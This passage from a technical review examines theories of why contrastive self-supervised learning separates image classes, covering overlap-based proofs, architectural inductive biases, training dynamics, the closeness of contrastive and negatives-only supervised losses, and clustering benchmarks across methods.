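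$$\text{linear-probe error}\;\le\;\tilde O\!\left(\frac{\alpha}{\rho_{\lfloor k/2\rfloor}^{2}}\right)$$

The symbol $\tilde O$ hides constants and a logarithmic factor in $k$. If we ignore these, the error is at most 4% when $\alpha$ is 1% and $\rho$ is 0.5. If $\rho$ is 0.05 instead, the bound is 400%, which is uninformative because the error can't exceed 100%.

The theorem holds even if a class consists of several disconnected groups, such as breeds of dog, as long as the encoder has enough outputs. It therefore predicts that classes will be linearly separable, but not that each class will be compact, because nothing in it implies that the encoder will place the breeds near each other.

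### How the pull passes along a chain

Zhang and colleagues use a graph whose nodes are images, with a link between two images that can produce the same view. They assume that the images of each class form a connected graph. If training brings every positive pair to within a distance $\varepsilon$, each link in a chain can add only a small distance, so images at the two ends of a short chain must also be fairly close. Their theorem turns this into a limit on the supervised loss:

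$$L_{\text{sup}}\;\le\; L_{\text{con}}+2D\varepsilon+4\sqrt{\alpha}+\frac{e}{\sqrt M}$$

$D$ is the largest radius of any class's graph, counted in links, and $\alpha$ is now the probability that the two views in a positive pair belong to different classes.

The extra terms are large for realistic values. With ten equally common classes, the rescaled supervised loss is 0 if all class means coincide and about −0.93 at neural collapse. If $D$ is 4, $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, $\alpha$ is zero and there are 510 negatives, the extra terms add up to 0.92, almost the whole range. An $\alpha$ of only 1% would add another 0.4. The theorem describes the mechanism precisely, but it can't explain an actual encoder's accuracy unless alignment is very tight. It also requires every positive pair to be close, including the rare pairs that a chain may depend on.

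Wang (2025), in *On Linear Separation Capacity of Self-Supervised Representation Learning*, asks how close two classes can be before learning from unlabelled data fails to separate them. Each class is a smooth surface, or manifold, of dimension $d$ in the space of inputs. With $n$ unaltered images, a graph-based method can learn linearly separable features if the gap between the classes is much larger than $(\log n/n)^{1/d}$. With altered copies of the images, the required gap is on the order of $(\log n/n)^{1/d_s}$, where $d_s$ counts only the dimensions that the alterations leave unchanged. Wang proves that no method can improve on either rate by more than a constant factor.

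For example, with 50,000 images, $d = 20$ and $d_s = 5$, altered copies reduce the required gap from 0.66 to 0.19, ignoring constants. Reaching 0.19 without altered copies would take about 17 quadrillion images. Once the classes are separable, the error of a logistic classifier on the features depends mainly on how well the classes are separated, and much less on the number of labels.

This result assumes that each alteration replaces some coordinates of an image with new random values, independently of the rest, and leaves the others unchanged. Cropping doesn't fit this assumption exactly. Wang also analyses a method that builds a graph of neighbouring images and their altered copies, rather than one that minimises InfoNCE. The theorem is good evidence that views contain useful information about classes, but weaker evidence that SimCLR extracts it in this way.

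### Measuring the overlap

Zhang and colleagues tested whether images of one class share views by varying the random crops used in training on CIFAR-10. They made 20 altered views of each image in a random subset and linked two images if their most similar views were close enough.

| Share of the image that a crop keeps | Linear accuracy (%) | Links between images |
|---|---|---|
| 99–100% | 25 | Most images have none |
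| 8–100% | 75 | 96.4% join images of the same class |
| 1–3% | 29 | 87.6% join images of different classes |

If links were random, 90% would join images of different classes, so links between the smallest crops carry almost no information about class. Accuracy is highest where images have many links and nearly all of them join images of the same class, as the argument predicts.

However, the measurement is partly circular. Pixel similarity is a poor guide to whether two views show the same thing, so Zhang and colleagues measured similarity using the features of a pretrained network. These features already tend to group images by class, which probably raises the share of links within classes.

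They also devised a measure of overlap that needs no labels, the share of confused views. A view is confused if some view of another image is at least as close to it as the farthest view of its own image. Measured before training, this share keeps rising as crops become stronger, while accuracy first rises and then falls. Strong crops also create overlap between classes, so the amount of overlap does not predict accuracy.

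A second measure, average relative confusion (ARC), worked better:

$$\mathrm{ARC}=\frac{1-\text{confusion after training}}{1-\text{confusion before training}}$$

If training reduces confusion from 90% to 50%, ARC is 5. ARC stays near 1 if the alterations are so weak that there is little confusion to begin with, or so strong that training can't remove it. ARC closely followed linear-probe accuracy across six kinds of alteration and a range of strengths for crops and colour changes, on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. This makes it useful for choosing alterations without labels. It is weaker support for the chain argument because it is calculated partly from the trained encoder's features, so it depends on how well training went as well as on overlap in the images.

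Saunshi, Ash and colleagues (2022) tested overlap more strictly in *Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases*. For each CIFAR-10 class, they trained a ResNet-18 on the class's 5,000 training images to identify which image each view came from. The networks were right more than 99.5% of the time on new views of the same images, even with SimCLR's full set of alterations. This accuracy implies that very few views could have come from two images.

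This is a serious problem for the proofs that rely on overlap. If views of different images never overlap, the graph has a separate part for each image, and HaoChen and colleagues' theorem gives no guarantee unless the encoder has about as many outputs as there are images. Saunshi and colleagues show that a little overlap hardly helps. If a classifier misidentifies a view's source image with probability $\tau$, the guarantee is useful only for an encoder whose loss is within roughly $\tau^2$ of the minimum. When $\tau$ is 0.5%, that margin is 0.000025, ignoring constants.

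When overlap is rare, breaking a chain also adds little to the loss. If a link accounts for 0.5% of positive pairs, changing the outputs for its two ends from identical to perpendicular adds about 0.01 to the loss at a temperature of 0.5. An encoder could easily offset that increase by spreading its other outputs more evenly.

The two sets of measurements are compatible because they use different definitions of overlap. Saunshi and colleagues trained a network to find any detail that identifies an image, while Zhang and colleagues used features in which views of different images can be similar. Two close-ups of grey fur may differ in a few pixels that a classifier can learn to use, yet have almost the same features in an encoder midway through contrastive training. The second step of the argument is therefore much more plausible for views that the encoder represents similarly than for views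 that are identical, but the outcome then depends on the network as well as on the images.

### Separation without overlap

Saunshi and colleagues prove that when views do not overlap, the images, the alterations and the loss are not enough to explain class separation. For any encoder with few outputs relative to the number of images, there is another whose loss is no higher but whose features are almost useless for classification. They prove this by reassigning outputs among the images, much as we moved the cats to opposite corners of the square.

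They illustrate this with inputs made of many coordinates, each +1 or −1. The class depends on the first few coordinates. To make a view, they multiply all the other coordinates by a random number between 0 and 1. The signs never change, so any view is enough to recover the original input, and no two inputs share a view. They then compare different encoders.

| Encoder | Contrastive loss | Accuracy (%) |
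|---|---|---|
| Ideal, constructed by hand | 4.939 | 100 |
| Scrambled, constructed by hand | 4.939 | 50 |
| Small neural network | 5.039 | 74.1 |
| Same network with weight decay | 5.040 | 89.5 |
| Linear | 5.134 | 99.5 |

The linear encoder has the highest loss of the five but almost perfect accuracy. Weight decay, which keeps the weights small, barely changes the network's loss but raises its accuracy by 15 points. So a lower loss does not guarantee better separation when the encoders differ.

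The same thing happened with real images. On CIFAR-10 with SimCLR's full set of alterations, a ResNet, a vision transformer and an MLP-Mixer (a network built from simple fully connected layers) behaved similarly. The differences grew when Saunshi and colleagues removed cropping and flipping. They then gave each image a few random-looking pixels that identified it in every view, so that no two images could share a view. The transformer and the MLP-Mixer reached a much lower loss than the ResNet, but their accuracy was close to guessing, while the ResNet still separated the classes well.

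This experiment is the strongest evidence that classes can become separable without shared views. It also shows that the encoder can break the chains, as the transformer and the MLP-Mixer did once the images contained something that made them easy to identify.

The architecture can still matter even when architectures behave similarly under ordinary alterations. Saunshi and colleagues slightly changed the ResNet and deliberately trained it towards a bad solution, which produced encoders with low loss but poor accuracy even under SimCLR's full alterations. Normal training evidently avoids those solutions.

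Their experiments on news articles are even harder to reconcile with the overlap theory. A model that averages word vectors classified the articles into four topics with about 90% accuracy, whichever alterations it trained on. When each view was either the first or second half of an article, a transformer and a recurrent network reached a low loss but classified poorly. Both classified well when the full article was also allowed as a view. Adding unaltered articles makes overlap less likely, so a theory based on overlap alone would predict worse classification.

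### Groups that the network can represent

One reply is to replace the graph's natural groups with groups that the network can implement. In *A Theoretical Study of Inductive Biases in Contrastive Learning*, HaoChen and Ma (2022) define a group as implementable if one of the network's outputs can be 1 for every view in the group and 0 for all other views. A group is minimal if the network cannot split it further into well-separated parts. The graph may have a separate part for every image, while a given network may be able to implement far fewer groups.

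They prove that if the minimal groups are about equal in size, an encoder with one output per group allows a linear classifier with an error of roughly $\alpha/\beta$. Here $\alpha$ is the probability that a positive pair crosses between groups, and $\beta$ measures how poorly the network splits a group. The error can therefore be low even when a class's views are not connected at all, provided the network cannot split the class well.

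HaoChen and Ma illustrate the effect of architecture with four disconnected clusters at the corners of a square in input space. A linear function can separate the left pair from the right pair, or the top from the bottom, but it cannot give one value to two diagonally opposite corners and another to the other two. A linear encoder therefore cannot learn that last grouping, even though the grouping keeps all views of the same image together.

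The effect can be very large with more dimensions. In a version of Saunshi and colleagues' example with 50 coordinates, five of which the alterations leave unchanged, a linear encoder needs only five outputs, but an unrestricted encoder with the lowest possible loss could still be useless with as many as 560 trillion outputs. HaoChen and Ma give an example in which the class depends on a small patch that can appear anywhere in the input. With a patch of three coordinates among 1,000, a convolutional network needs eight outputs because it applies the same filters at every position, while a fully connected network can minimise the loss and still fail with almost 4,000 outputs.

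HaoChen and Ma tested whether real networks behave this way by training four architectures on CIFAR-10 and estimating how well each could divide held-out images into 10 to 300 groups without splitting positive pairs. Lower estimates mean that fewer pairs are split.

| Number of groups | ResNet-18 | ResNet-101 | Wide ResNet | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.131 | 0.053 | 0.080 | 0.072 |
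| 30 | 0.166 | 0.090 | 0.093 | 0.108 |
| 100 | 0.224 | 0.163 | 0.138 | 0.168 |
| 300 | 0.521 | 0.459 | 0.340 | 0.389 |

All four networks divided the images well into ten groups but much worse into 300. Some increase in the measure is unavoidable with more groups, because it is an average over directions and the best directions are included first. But if images hardly share views, the graph allows a nearly perfect division into 300 groups, and none of the networks came close to it.

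Saunshi and colleagues' ResNet-18 could tell 5,000 images apart, which seems to conflict with this result, but it had learned to identify those particular images, whereas HaoChen and Ma tested images that their network had not seen. A network may memorise where each training image belongs without having a general rule that splits new images just as finely. HaoChen and Ma's experiment supports a limit on what training finds, but cannot establish what the architecture could represent with other weights. They call large values at 300 groups a "crude surrogate" for their assumption. Their theory also covers a loss close to that of Barlow Twins, not InfoNCE, and requires the number of outputs to match the number of groups.

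### Solutions that training reaches

A second reply concerns the path training takes through possible solutions. In *Dynamics Over Landscape*, Calder and Lee (2026) prove that SimCLR's loss has stable local minima in which images of different classes are mapped to the same point. An optimiser that moved each output independently could stay at such a minimum, but a neural network can't move its outputs independently, because changing a weight to improve the output for one cat image also changes the outputs for other images.

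Calder and Lee describe this coupling with the neural tangent kernel. For two inputs and a network with a single output, it is

$$K_{ij}=\nabla_w f(x_i)\cdot\nabla_w f(x_j)$$

where $\nabla_w f(x_i)$ lists how much each weight affects the output for $x_i$. A large positive value means that a training step which raises the output for one input also raises it for the other. If this is true for pairs of cats and for pairs of dogs, but not for a cat and a dog, training tends to move each class as a group.

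To measure this for two classes of equal size, they use a vector $v$ with a positive entry for every cat view and an equal negative entry for every dog view, scaled to length 1. The alignment of the kernel with the classes is $\delta=v^{\top}Kv$. Calder and Lee prove that if $\delta$ stays high enough during an early period of training, the separation between the two classes grows at least roughly as fast as

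$$e^{2\delta t/(nm\tau)}$$

for $n$ images with $m$ views each and a temperature $\tau$. Before the period ends, the separation overtakes the spread within classes. A few outliers may still lie on the wrong side, and ruling them out requires a larger margin.

The proof uses a simplified form of SimCLR, with a fixed set of views and a single output that starts close to zero. It still assumes that the views within each class form a connected graph. But Calder and Lee link views by how similar they look, so linked views don't have to be identical. This makes the assumption easier to reconcile with Saunshi and colleagues' finding that almost every view can be traced to one image.

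In experiments on synthetic shapes, images, text and solutions of differential equations, $\delta$ rose sharply before the classes separated. The theorem predicts this order, but the order does not prove that one caused the other. Calculating $\delta$ requires the class labels, and a high value means that the network's updates are already organised by class. The theorem explains how organised updates produce organised features, but not how the updates become organised. Calder and Lee suggest that ordinary training drives networks towards this state, and leave the reason open. Measuring $\delta$ on Saunshi and colleagues' images with identifying pixels could test their account. If it is right, $\delta$ should rise for the ResNet and stay low for the transformer.

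## How close the contrastive loss is to a supervised one

The contrastive loss pushes each image of a cat away from other images of cats, and these same-class negatives are an obstacle to learning classes. In the 2025 paper that introduced directional CDNV, Luthra and colleagues proved that using labels only to remove same-class negatives would hardly change the loss when there are many classes. Their proof makes no assumptions about shared views or the network, so it is much more general than the chain argument. However, the result holds equally for meaningless classes, which limits how much it can explain.

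### Leaving out same-class negatives

The label-free loss in the theorem is the version of InfoNCE that leaves the positive out of the denominator, with a temperature of 1. For an anchor $z$ with positive $z^+$, let $P$ be the sum of $\exp(s(z,z'))$ over all views $z'$ of other images in the anchor's class. Let $Q$ be the same sum over all views of images in other classes. The contrastive loss and the negatives-only supervised contrastive loss (NSCL) are then

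$$\ell_{\text{con}}=-\log\frac{\exp(s(z,z^+))}{P+Q},\qquad \ell_{\text{NSCL}}=-\log\frac{\exp(s(z,z^+))}{Q}$$

NSCL uses labels only to decide which negatives to leave out. The positive is still another view of the same image, so nothing in NSCL directly pulls images of two different cats together. The better-known supervised contrastive loss does, because it treats all images of a class as positives.

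In the earlier example with a temperature of 0.5, the exponentials were 4.95 for the other view of the tabby, 3.32 for the black cat and 1.00 for the truck. The contrastive loss is −log(4.95/4.32), or about −0.14. NSCL leaves out the black cat, so it is −log(4.95/1.00), or about −1.60. These losses can be negative because the positive is no longer in the denominator. The difference is large because one of the only two negatives is a cat. With a thousand equally common classes, only about one negative in a thousand would be a cat.

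### The bound and its proof

Subtracting one loss from the other leaves $\log(1+P/Q)$. Cosine similarity lies between −1 and 1, so every exponential lies between $1/e$ and $e$. Suppose there are $C$ classes with $n$ images each, and $K$ views of each image. Then $P$ has at most $Kn$ terms, each no larger than $e$, and $Q$ has $Kn(C-1)$ terms, each at least $1/e$. The ratio $P/Q$ is therefore at most $e^2/(C-1)$, and averaging over anchors gives

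$$0\;\le\;L_{\text{con}}-L_{\text{NSCL}}\;\le\;\log\!\left(1+\frac{e^2}{C-1}\right)$$

The upper limit is about 0.60 for 10 classes, 0.072 for 100 and 0.0074 for 1,000.

We can judge these numbers by how much NSCL itself can vary. With $C$ classes, an encoder that gives every image the same output has an NSCL loss $1+1/(C-1)$ above the lowest possible value. The bound is 54% of that distance for 10 classes, 7% for 100 and 0.7% for 1,000. For two classes, the bound is 2.13, more than the whole distance of 2. The contrastive loss on ImageNet is therefore very close to NSCL for the thousand standard classes, but the theorem guarantees much less if we sort the same images into ten broad groups.

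Luthra and colleagues checked the prediction by training SimCLR on random subsets of classes from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and mini-ImageNet. The difference between the losses shrank as the number of classes grew. It increased slightly during training but always stayed below the bound. We should expect this increase if classes become more compact, because greater similarity between images of the same class raises $P$. With 100 classes, the difference is about 0.010 when all images are equally similar and 0.027 at neural collapse. A smaller difference therefore doesn't indicate better-separated classes.

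The theorem compares losses computed over the whole dataset, whereas practical training uses batches. The paper also has a bound for batches, but it is much weaker because the proof has to allow for batches with unusually many images of one class. For 1,000 classes and batches of 1,024 images, this bound is about 0.48 at best.

### Why the bound weakens at low temperatures

The 2025 theorem covers only a temperature of 1. We can extend it by repeating the proof with a temperature $\tau$. Each exponential then lies between $e^{-1/\tau}$ and $e^{1/\tau}$, so the upper limit becomes

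$$\log\!\left(1+\frac{e^{2/\tau}}{C-1}\right)$$

The same factor, $e^{2/\tau}$, appears in a follow-up by Luthra, Mishra and Galanti (2025), *On the Alignment Between Supervised and Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning*. The factor grows very quickly as the temperature falls. The last column of the table shows how much lower NSCL is for the best possible encoder than for one that gives every image the same output.

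| Temperature | Bound, 10 classes | Bound, 100 classes | Bound, 1,000 classes | Fall in NSCL from constant to best encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.072 | 0.0074 | 1.0–1.1 |
| 0.5 | 1.96 | 0.44 | 0.053 | 2.0–2.2 |
| 0.3 | 4.48 | 2.19 | 0.58 | 3.3–3.7 |
| 0.1 | 17.8 | 15.4 | 13.1 | 10.0–11.1 |

At a temperature of 0.1, the bound is uninformative even for 1,000 classes, and it would fall below 0.1 only with more than four billion classes. Wang and Liu got their best probe accuracy on CIFAR-100 at a temperature of 0.3, where the bound is about two-thirds of the distance in the last column.

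This weakness comes partly from the proof, which allows for a worst case that is impossible with more than two classes, where the embeddings of all images in a class point the same way and those of all other images point the opposite way. But the losses can also differ greatly in practice. If 100 classes reached neural collapse, the losses would differ by 0.027 at a temperature of 1 and by 5.5 at 0.1. A low temperature gives more weight to an anchor's nearest neighbours, so same-class negatives can dominate the denominator even when they are a small share of the batch.

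### The best possible features under each loss

Luthra and colleagues also worked out which features minimise NSCL. If the classes are balanced and the output has at least $C-1$ dimensions, every minimiser maps all images of a class to a single point, and these points form the simplex seen in neural collapse.

Minimizing the loss collapses each class, even though the loss never pulls two images of cats together, because all images of cats have the same negatives, namely all the images that don't show cats. The best position for one image of a cat is therefore also the best position for every other. In the proof, the average of the exponentials is at least the exponential of the average similarity, so the loss is lowest when an anchor is equally similar to all images of other classes. That similarity is lowest when the class means sum to zero and have length 1. An average of vectors of length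 1 can have length 1 only if the vectors are identical, so all images in a class must have the same vector.

The proof assumes that the output for every view can take any value. A real network may be unable to reach such a solution, or may reach it only on its training images.

The label-free loss doesn't share this minimum. Luthra and colleagues point out that collapsed features would contain only the class labels, which a label-free loss can't single out. With 100 classes and 128 output dimensions, the contrastive loss is higher at neural collapse than when all images are spread evenly over the sphere, by about 0.003 at a temperature of 1 and about 5.0 at a temperature of 0.1. The loss therefore hardly distinguishes between perfect class structure and none at a temperature of 1, and strongly favours the even spread at 0.1.

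### A proof that label-free training can collapse classes

*Hard-Negative Sampling for Contrastive Learning* (Jiang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) seems to contradict this. It proves that neural collapse can minimise a contrastive loss even when the negatives include images from the anchor's own class. The proof covers a broad family of losses, including InfoNCE, but requires that the classes are equally common and the output has enough dimensions.

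The crucial assumption is that the two members of a positive pair are independent given their class, as in the earliest proofs about contrastive learning. On average, the positive for a tabby would then be exactly as similar to it as a negative that shows a cat, so the pull from the positive would cancel the push from that negative. Only the pushes between classes would remain, and collapsing each class would minimise them. Such pairs in effect supply the labels, but two crops of one photograph don't satisfy the assumption, and Jiang and colleagues say that it is impossible to guarantee in practice.

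They also prove that the loss reaches its minimum at neural collapse when labels are used to exclude same-class negatives, as in NSCL. The proof doesn't require independent positives, so it applies when the positive pair is two views of one image.

They tested both cases on synthetic data with three classes of 100 points each. When they drew positives at random from the anchor's class, the classes collapsed whether or not the negatives included points from that class. When they made positives by adding a little noise to the same point, the classes collapsed only if they used labels to exclude same-class negatives, so the label-free loss did not produce neural collapse even on this very simple data. These results fit the theory well.

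Training can also miss the minimum loss even when the theorem applies. Knowing the best possible features is therefore not enough to predict what a network learns. On CIFAR-100, Jiang and colleagues drew positives from the anchor's class and negatives from other classes. After 400 epochs the loss was 0.3384, above the theoretical minimum of 0.3105, and the class means had not formed a simplex. When they chose negatives similar to the anchor more often, the loss reached 0.3106.

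### What removing the negatives does for accuracy

Luthra and colleagues also trained a network with NSCL. The table compares its test accuracy with the contrastive network's, reported earlier. Both results use classifiers built from 100 labelled images per class.

| Test accuracy (%) | Nearest-centre, contrastive | Nearest-centre, NSCL | Linear probe, contrastive | Linear probe, NSCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
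| CIFAR-10 | 85.3 | 95.7 | 86.3 | 95.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 57.3 | 70.8 | 61.7 | 73.7 |
| mini-ImageNet | 69.0 | 79.8 | 72.9 | 81.3 |

Using labels only to remove some negatives improved accuracy by 8 to 14 points on every dataset. The improvement in points was larger on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, although the bound is much tighter for 100 classes. The relative change in errors fits the theory better. The contrastive network's probe made about three times as many errors as the NSCL network's on CIFAR-10, but about one and a half times as many on each dataset with 100 classes.

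The two networks differed much less in NSCL loss than in accuracy. Luthra and colleagues, who measured the losses, interpret their similarity as evidence that contrastive training also minimises NSCL. But networks with similar NSCL losses can have very different class structure. The encoder in Zhang and colleagues' proof gives each image its own random point, so it is useless for classification. Yet on a 128-dimensional sphere, with 100 classes and a temperature of 1, its NSCL loss would be only about 0.014 above the minimum. The theorem's bound for 100 classes, 0.072, is about five times as large.

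The 2025 paper acknowledges that two losses can be close in value without having similar minimisers or producing similar features. The follow-up therefore compares the features directly.

### Do the two losses produce similar features?

In the follow-up, Luthra and colleagues trained ResNet-50s with the contrastive loss, NSCL, the supervised contrastive loss and cross-entropy. Their theory assumes that the contrastive and NSCL networks start from the same weights and are trained on the same batches with the same alterations, so that only the loss differs. They compared features using centred kernel alignment (CKA), where a score of 1 means the images are arranged identically in both sets of features. They computed CKA from cosine similarities instead of the dot products used in the earlier version.

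After 1,000 epochs on Tiny-ImageNet, the contrastive network had a CKA of 0.87 with the NSCL network, but only 0.043 with the network trained on the supervised contrastive loss. Contrastive training therefore arranges images very similarly to NSCL and very differently from the supervised contrastive loss, which pulls whole classes together.

The similarity to NSCL rose with the number of classes used in training. It was also higher at a temperature of 1.0 than at 0.5 or 0.1, as we would expect from the factor $e^{2/\tau}$. It fell when training continued well beyond 1,000 epochs, plausibly because the two losses have different minima, so small differences between them can accumulate.

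In *Self-Supervised Learning Supervised Learning* (Galanti and Luthra, 2026), CKA after 300 epochs with a ResNet-50 was 0.81 on CIFAR-10, 0.91 on CIFAR-100 and 0.87 on mini-ImageNet. The values for a vision transformer were within 0.02 of these. CKA differed between CIFAR-100 and mini-ImageNet even though both have 100 classes, so the number of classes isn't the only influence.

The networks' weights diverged while their features remained similar. This is possible because very different weights can produce nearly the same arrangement of images.

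#### The limits of the theory

The follow-up also has a theorem about this similarity. Let $\Sigma$ be the table of cosine similarities between all pairs of images, $H$ the sum of the learning rates over all training steps, and $B$ the batch size. With high probability,

$$\|\Sigma_{\text{con}}-\Sigma_{\text{NSCL}}\|_F\;\le\;\exp\!\left(\frac{H}{2\tau^2B}\right)\frac{H\,\Delta}{\tau\sqrt B},\qquad \Delta=\frac{2e^{2/\tau}\,(1/C+\epsilon)}{1-1/C-\epsilon}$$

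The left side is the square root of the sum of squared differences between the two tables. The term $\epsilon$ allows for chance variation in the batches. Each training step can add a new difference, because one loss has extra negatives, and can amplify existing differences. This amplification produces the exponential. The proof analyzes a simplified process that adjusts the similarities directly instead of the network's weights.

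For long training runs, the bound is far too large to be useful. With 50,000 images, 100 classes, a temperature of 1 and learning rates like those in the experiments, it is about three billion after 1,000 epochs, although the distance can't exceed 100,000. Luthra and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can become uninformative after the first few epochs of large-scale training.

One of their examples also understates $\Delta$, putting it at about 0.01 for 1,000 classes and batches of 512. At a temperature of 1, the formula gives at least 1.7. Without $\epsilon$ it gives 0.015, so the example probably ignores chance variation. The measured similarities therefore support the claim that the features stay close much better than the theorem does.

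#### How much supervision NSCL contains

The follow-up also reports test accuracy for all four losses. Each cell gives nearest-centre accuracy, then linear-probe accuracy.

| Test accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | mini-ImageNet | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 88.4 / 90.2 | 54.6 / 65.7 | 60.8 / 65.3 | 40.6 / 44.6 |
| NSCL | 94.5 / 94.1 | 60.1 / 68.4 | 63.9 / 72.6 | 40.8 / 45.8 |
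| Supervised contrastive | 94.9 / 94.7 | 64.1 / 69.5 | 74.8 / 76.0 | 48.6 / 48.7 |
| Cross-entropy | 93.0 / 93.4 | 67.4 / 68.0 | 75.2 / 74.0 | 48.3 / 52.6 |

On CIFAR-10, where NSCL uses labels to remove about a tenth of the negatives, it is nearly as accurate as the supervised contrastive loss and slightly more accurate than cross-entropy. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, it removes only about one negative in 200. Its probe accuracy there is 1.2 points higher than that of contrastive training, whereas cross-entropy is 8 points higher than contrastive training. The nearest-centre results show the same pattern.

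As the number of classes grows, the contrastive loss approaches NSCL, but NSCL also makes less use of the labels, so the phrase "approximately supervised" can mislead. The high similarity on Tiny-ImageNet is at least as much evidence that NSCL is a weak form of supervision there as that contrastive training is a strong one. Galanti and Luthra write that contrastive learning on ImageNet is "already very close to its supervised counterpart". The contrastive loss is close to the NSCL loss at a temperature of 1, but it doesn't follow that contrastive features are close to those of an ordinary supervised classifier. Galanti and Luthra add that their results do not make the two kinds of learning identical or labels irrelevant.

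### The bound also holds for random labels

The main objection to the theorem as an explanation is that it applies to every balanced labelling of the images. The proof depends on how many images are in each class, but not on what they show. If we shuffle CIFAR-100's labels at random, each "class" contains 500 unrelated images, but at a temperature of 1 the contrastive loss is still within 0.072 of NSCL for these classes. Yet no classifier could predict the shuffled labels of held-out images better than chance, whatever features it used. Closeness to NSCL therefore isn't enough to make classes separable.

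Luthra and colleagues state openly that the contrastive loss approximates a supervised loss for all labellings at once, and they treat this as a strength. It makes the theorem unusually general. But explaining class separation requires showing why cats end up near other cats and not near a random selection of animals and vehicles, and the theorem treats these two groupings alike. In fact, the difference between the losses would usually be smaller for the random grouping, because its members are less similar to one another.

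The features that minimise NSCL collapse each class to a point, whether the labels are real or shuffled. So we also can't conclude that contrastive training groups real classes from the facts that it lowers NSCL and that minimising NSCL collapses classes, because the same reasoning applies equally well to random classes.

The same objection applies to the theorem about features, which also depends only on the number and balance of the classes. A useful control would be to train a network with NSCL on shuffled labels and measure its CKA with the contrastive network. On Tiny-ImageNet, I expect a value at least as high as the 0.87 for real labels, because removing a random 0.5% of the negatives should change training less than removing images of the anchor's own class, which the loss tends to push away harder. If the control did score that high, the 0.87 would be little evidence about the real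 classes.

The theorem helps explain why same-class negatives don't ruin contrastive training. With many classes and a high temperature, they contribute too little to the loss to matter much. But the theorem doesn't identify what makes the images group together.

A bound that covers all labellings equally can't explain why training made real classes easier to predict but not the most random of Ben-Shaul and colleagues' targets. The cause must distinguish real classes from arbitrary ones. Shared views, the network's architecture and the course of training could each do this. The cause need not favour a single labelling, since Luthra and colleagues found that features can separate several visible properties at once.

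## Contrastive training compared with other objectives

If classes become separable because the loss pushes different images apart, encoders trained without negatives should separate them less well. VICReg, BYOL and DINO have no negatives, and masked autoencoders don't compare views, so they can all serve as controls. In one experiment, directional CDNV fell with VICReg, MAE and DINOv2 as well as with SimCLR, which suggests that negatives are not essential. But the experiment used one small collection of photographs, and a low directional CDNV doesn't guarantee that an image's neighbours share its class.

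### Clustering as a test

A clustering algorithm sorts images into groups using only their features. If the groups match the classes, the classes must already stand out in the features. This is usually a harder test than a linear probe, because without labels the algorithm cannot learn which directions to ignore. In the earlier example, cats and dogs differ slightly in one coordinate and vary widely in the other. An algorithm that keeps distances within groups small would split the images at the middle of the widely varying coordinate, so each group would be half cats and half dogs.

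Adjusted mutual information (AMI) measures how well the clusters $V$ match the true classes $U$:

$$\mathrm{AMI}(U,V)=\frac{I(U,V)-\mathbb{E}[I]}{\tfrac12\big(H(U)+H(V)\big)-\mathbb{E}[I]}$$

The entropy $H$ is the uncertainty about an image's class or cluster. The mutual information $I$ is how much knowing an image's cluster reduces the uncertainty about its class, and $\mathbb{E}[I]$ is the reduction expected by chance. AMI is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for random clusters. It also falls when the number of clusters differs from the number of classes. For example, if ten equal classes each split into five equal, pure clusters, $I$ is log 10, the cluster entropy $H(V)$ is log 50, and AMI is about 0.74.

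The silhouette score measures how compact and distinct the groups are. For each image, let $a$ be the average distance to the rest of its own group and $b$ the average distance to the nearest other group. The score is the average over images of

$$\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

The silhouette score ranges from −1 to 1 and, like CDNV, counts spread in every direction. In the earlier 100-dimensional example, two images of one class typically lie 7.04 apart and two images of different classes 7.32 apart. The silhouette score is therefore only about 0.04, even though the nearest-centre rule with known centres makes almost no mistakes.

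### Five training methods on 26 datasets

*An Empirical Study into Clustering of Unseen Datasets with Self-Supervised Encoders* (Lowe, Haurum et al., 2024) took encoders trained only on ImageNet and clustered their features on 26 datasets, ranging from ImageNet's validation images to handwritten digits, satellite photographs and tumour tissue. The encoders were trained with supervision or with MoCo v3, DINO, VICReg or MAE. The study used both a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B (a mid-sized vision transformer) for every method except MAE, which works only with transformers, and VICReg, which had no public ViT-B.

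They tried five clustering algorithms. For each encoder, they chose the settings on ImageNet's training images and kept them for every other dataset. The table shows results for agglomerative clustering, which starts with every image as its own group and repeatedly merges the closest groups. Each cell gives two AMI scores, the first when the algorithm determined when to stop merging and the second when it was given the true number of classes.

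| AMI (%), ResNet-50 | ImageNet | Car models | CIFAR-10 | MNIST (handwritten digits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 3 / 2 | 2 / 2 | 4 / 2 | 37 / 23 |
| Supervised | 68 / 73 | 26 / 23 | 54 / 67 | 59 / 82 |
| MoCo v3 | 47 / 49 | 12 / 12 | 64 / 64 | 85 / 87 |
| DINO | 47 / 48 | 15 / 15 | 45 / 48 | 70 / 74 |
| VICReg | 45 / 49 | 13 / 13 | 47 / 53 | 77 / 81 |

The supervised encoder leads MoCo v3 by a wide margin on ImageNet and car models in every setting. MoCo v3's ten-point lead on CIFAR-10 is much less robust. When the algorithm set the number of clusters itself, it divided the supervised features into 54 clusters and MoCo v3's into 14, and AMI penalises extra clusters even if they are pure. With the correct number, ten, the supervised encoder leads by three points. Averaged over all the clustering methods, the two encoders tie at 57. On MNIST, using the correct number cuts MoCo v3's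 lead from 26 points to five, again because the supervised features had produced far too many clusters (73, compared with 11).

DINO and VICReg are within two points of MoCo v3 on ImageNet, although neither uses negatives. They do worse than MoCo v3 on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, so four datasets are too few to draw a conclusion. Averaging the published scores over larger groups of datasets and all the clustering methods gives a more stable comparison.

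| Difference in AMI from the supervised encoder (points) | 5 datasets like ImageNet | 8 datasets far from ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| MoCo v3, ResNet-50 | −9 | +4 |
| DINO, ResNet-50 | −14 | +3 |
| VICReg, ResNet-50 | −12 | +4 |
| MoCo v3, ViT-B | −9 | +4 |
| DINO, ViT-B | −5 | +6 |
| MAE, ViT-B | −39 | −6 |

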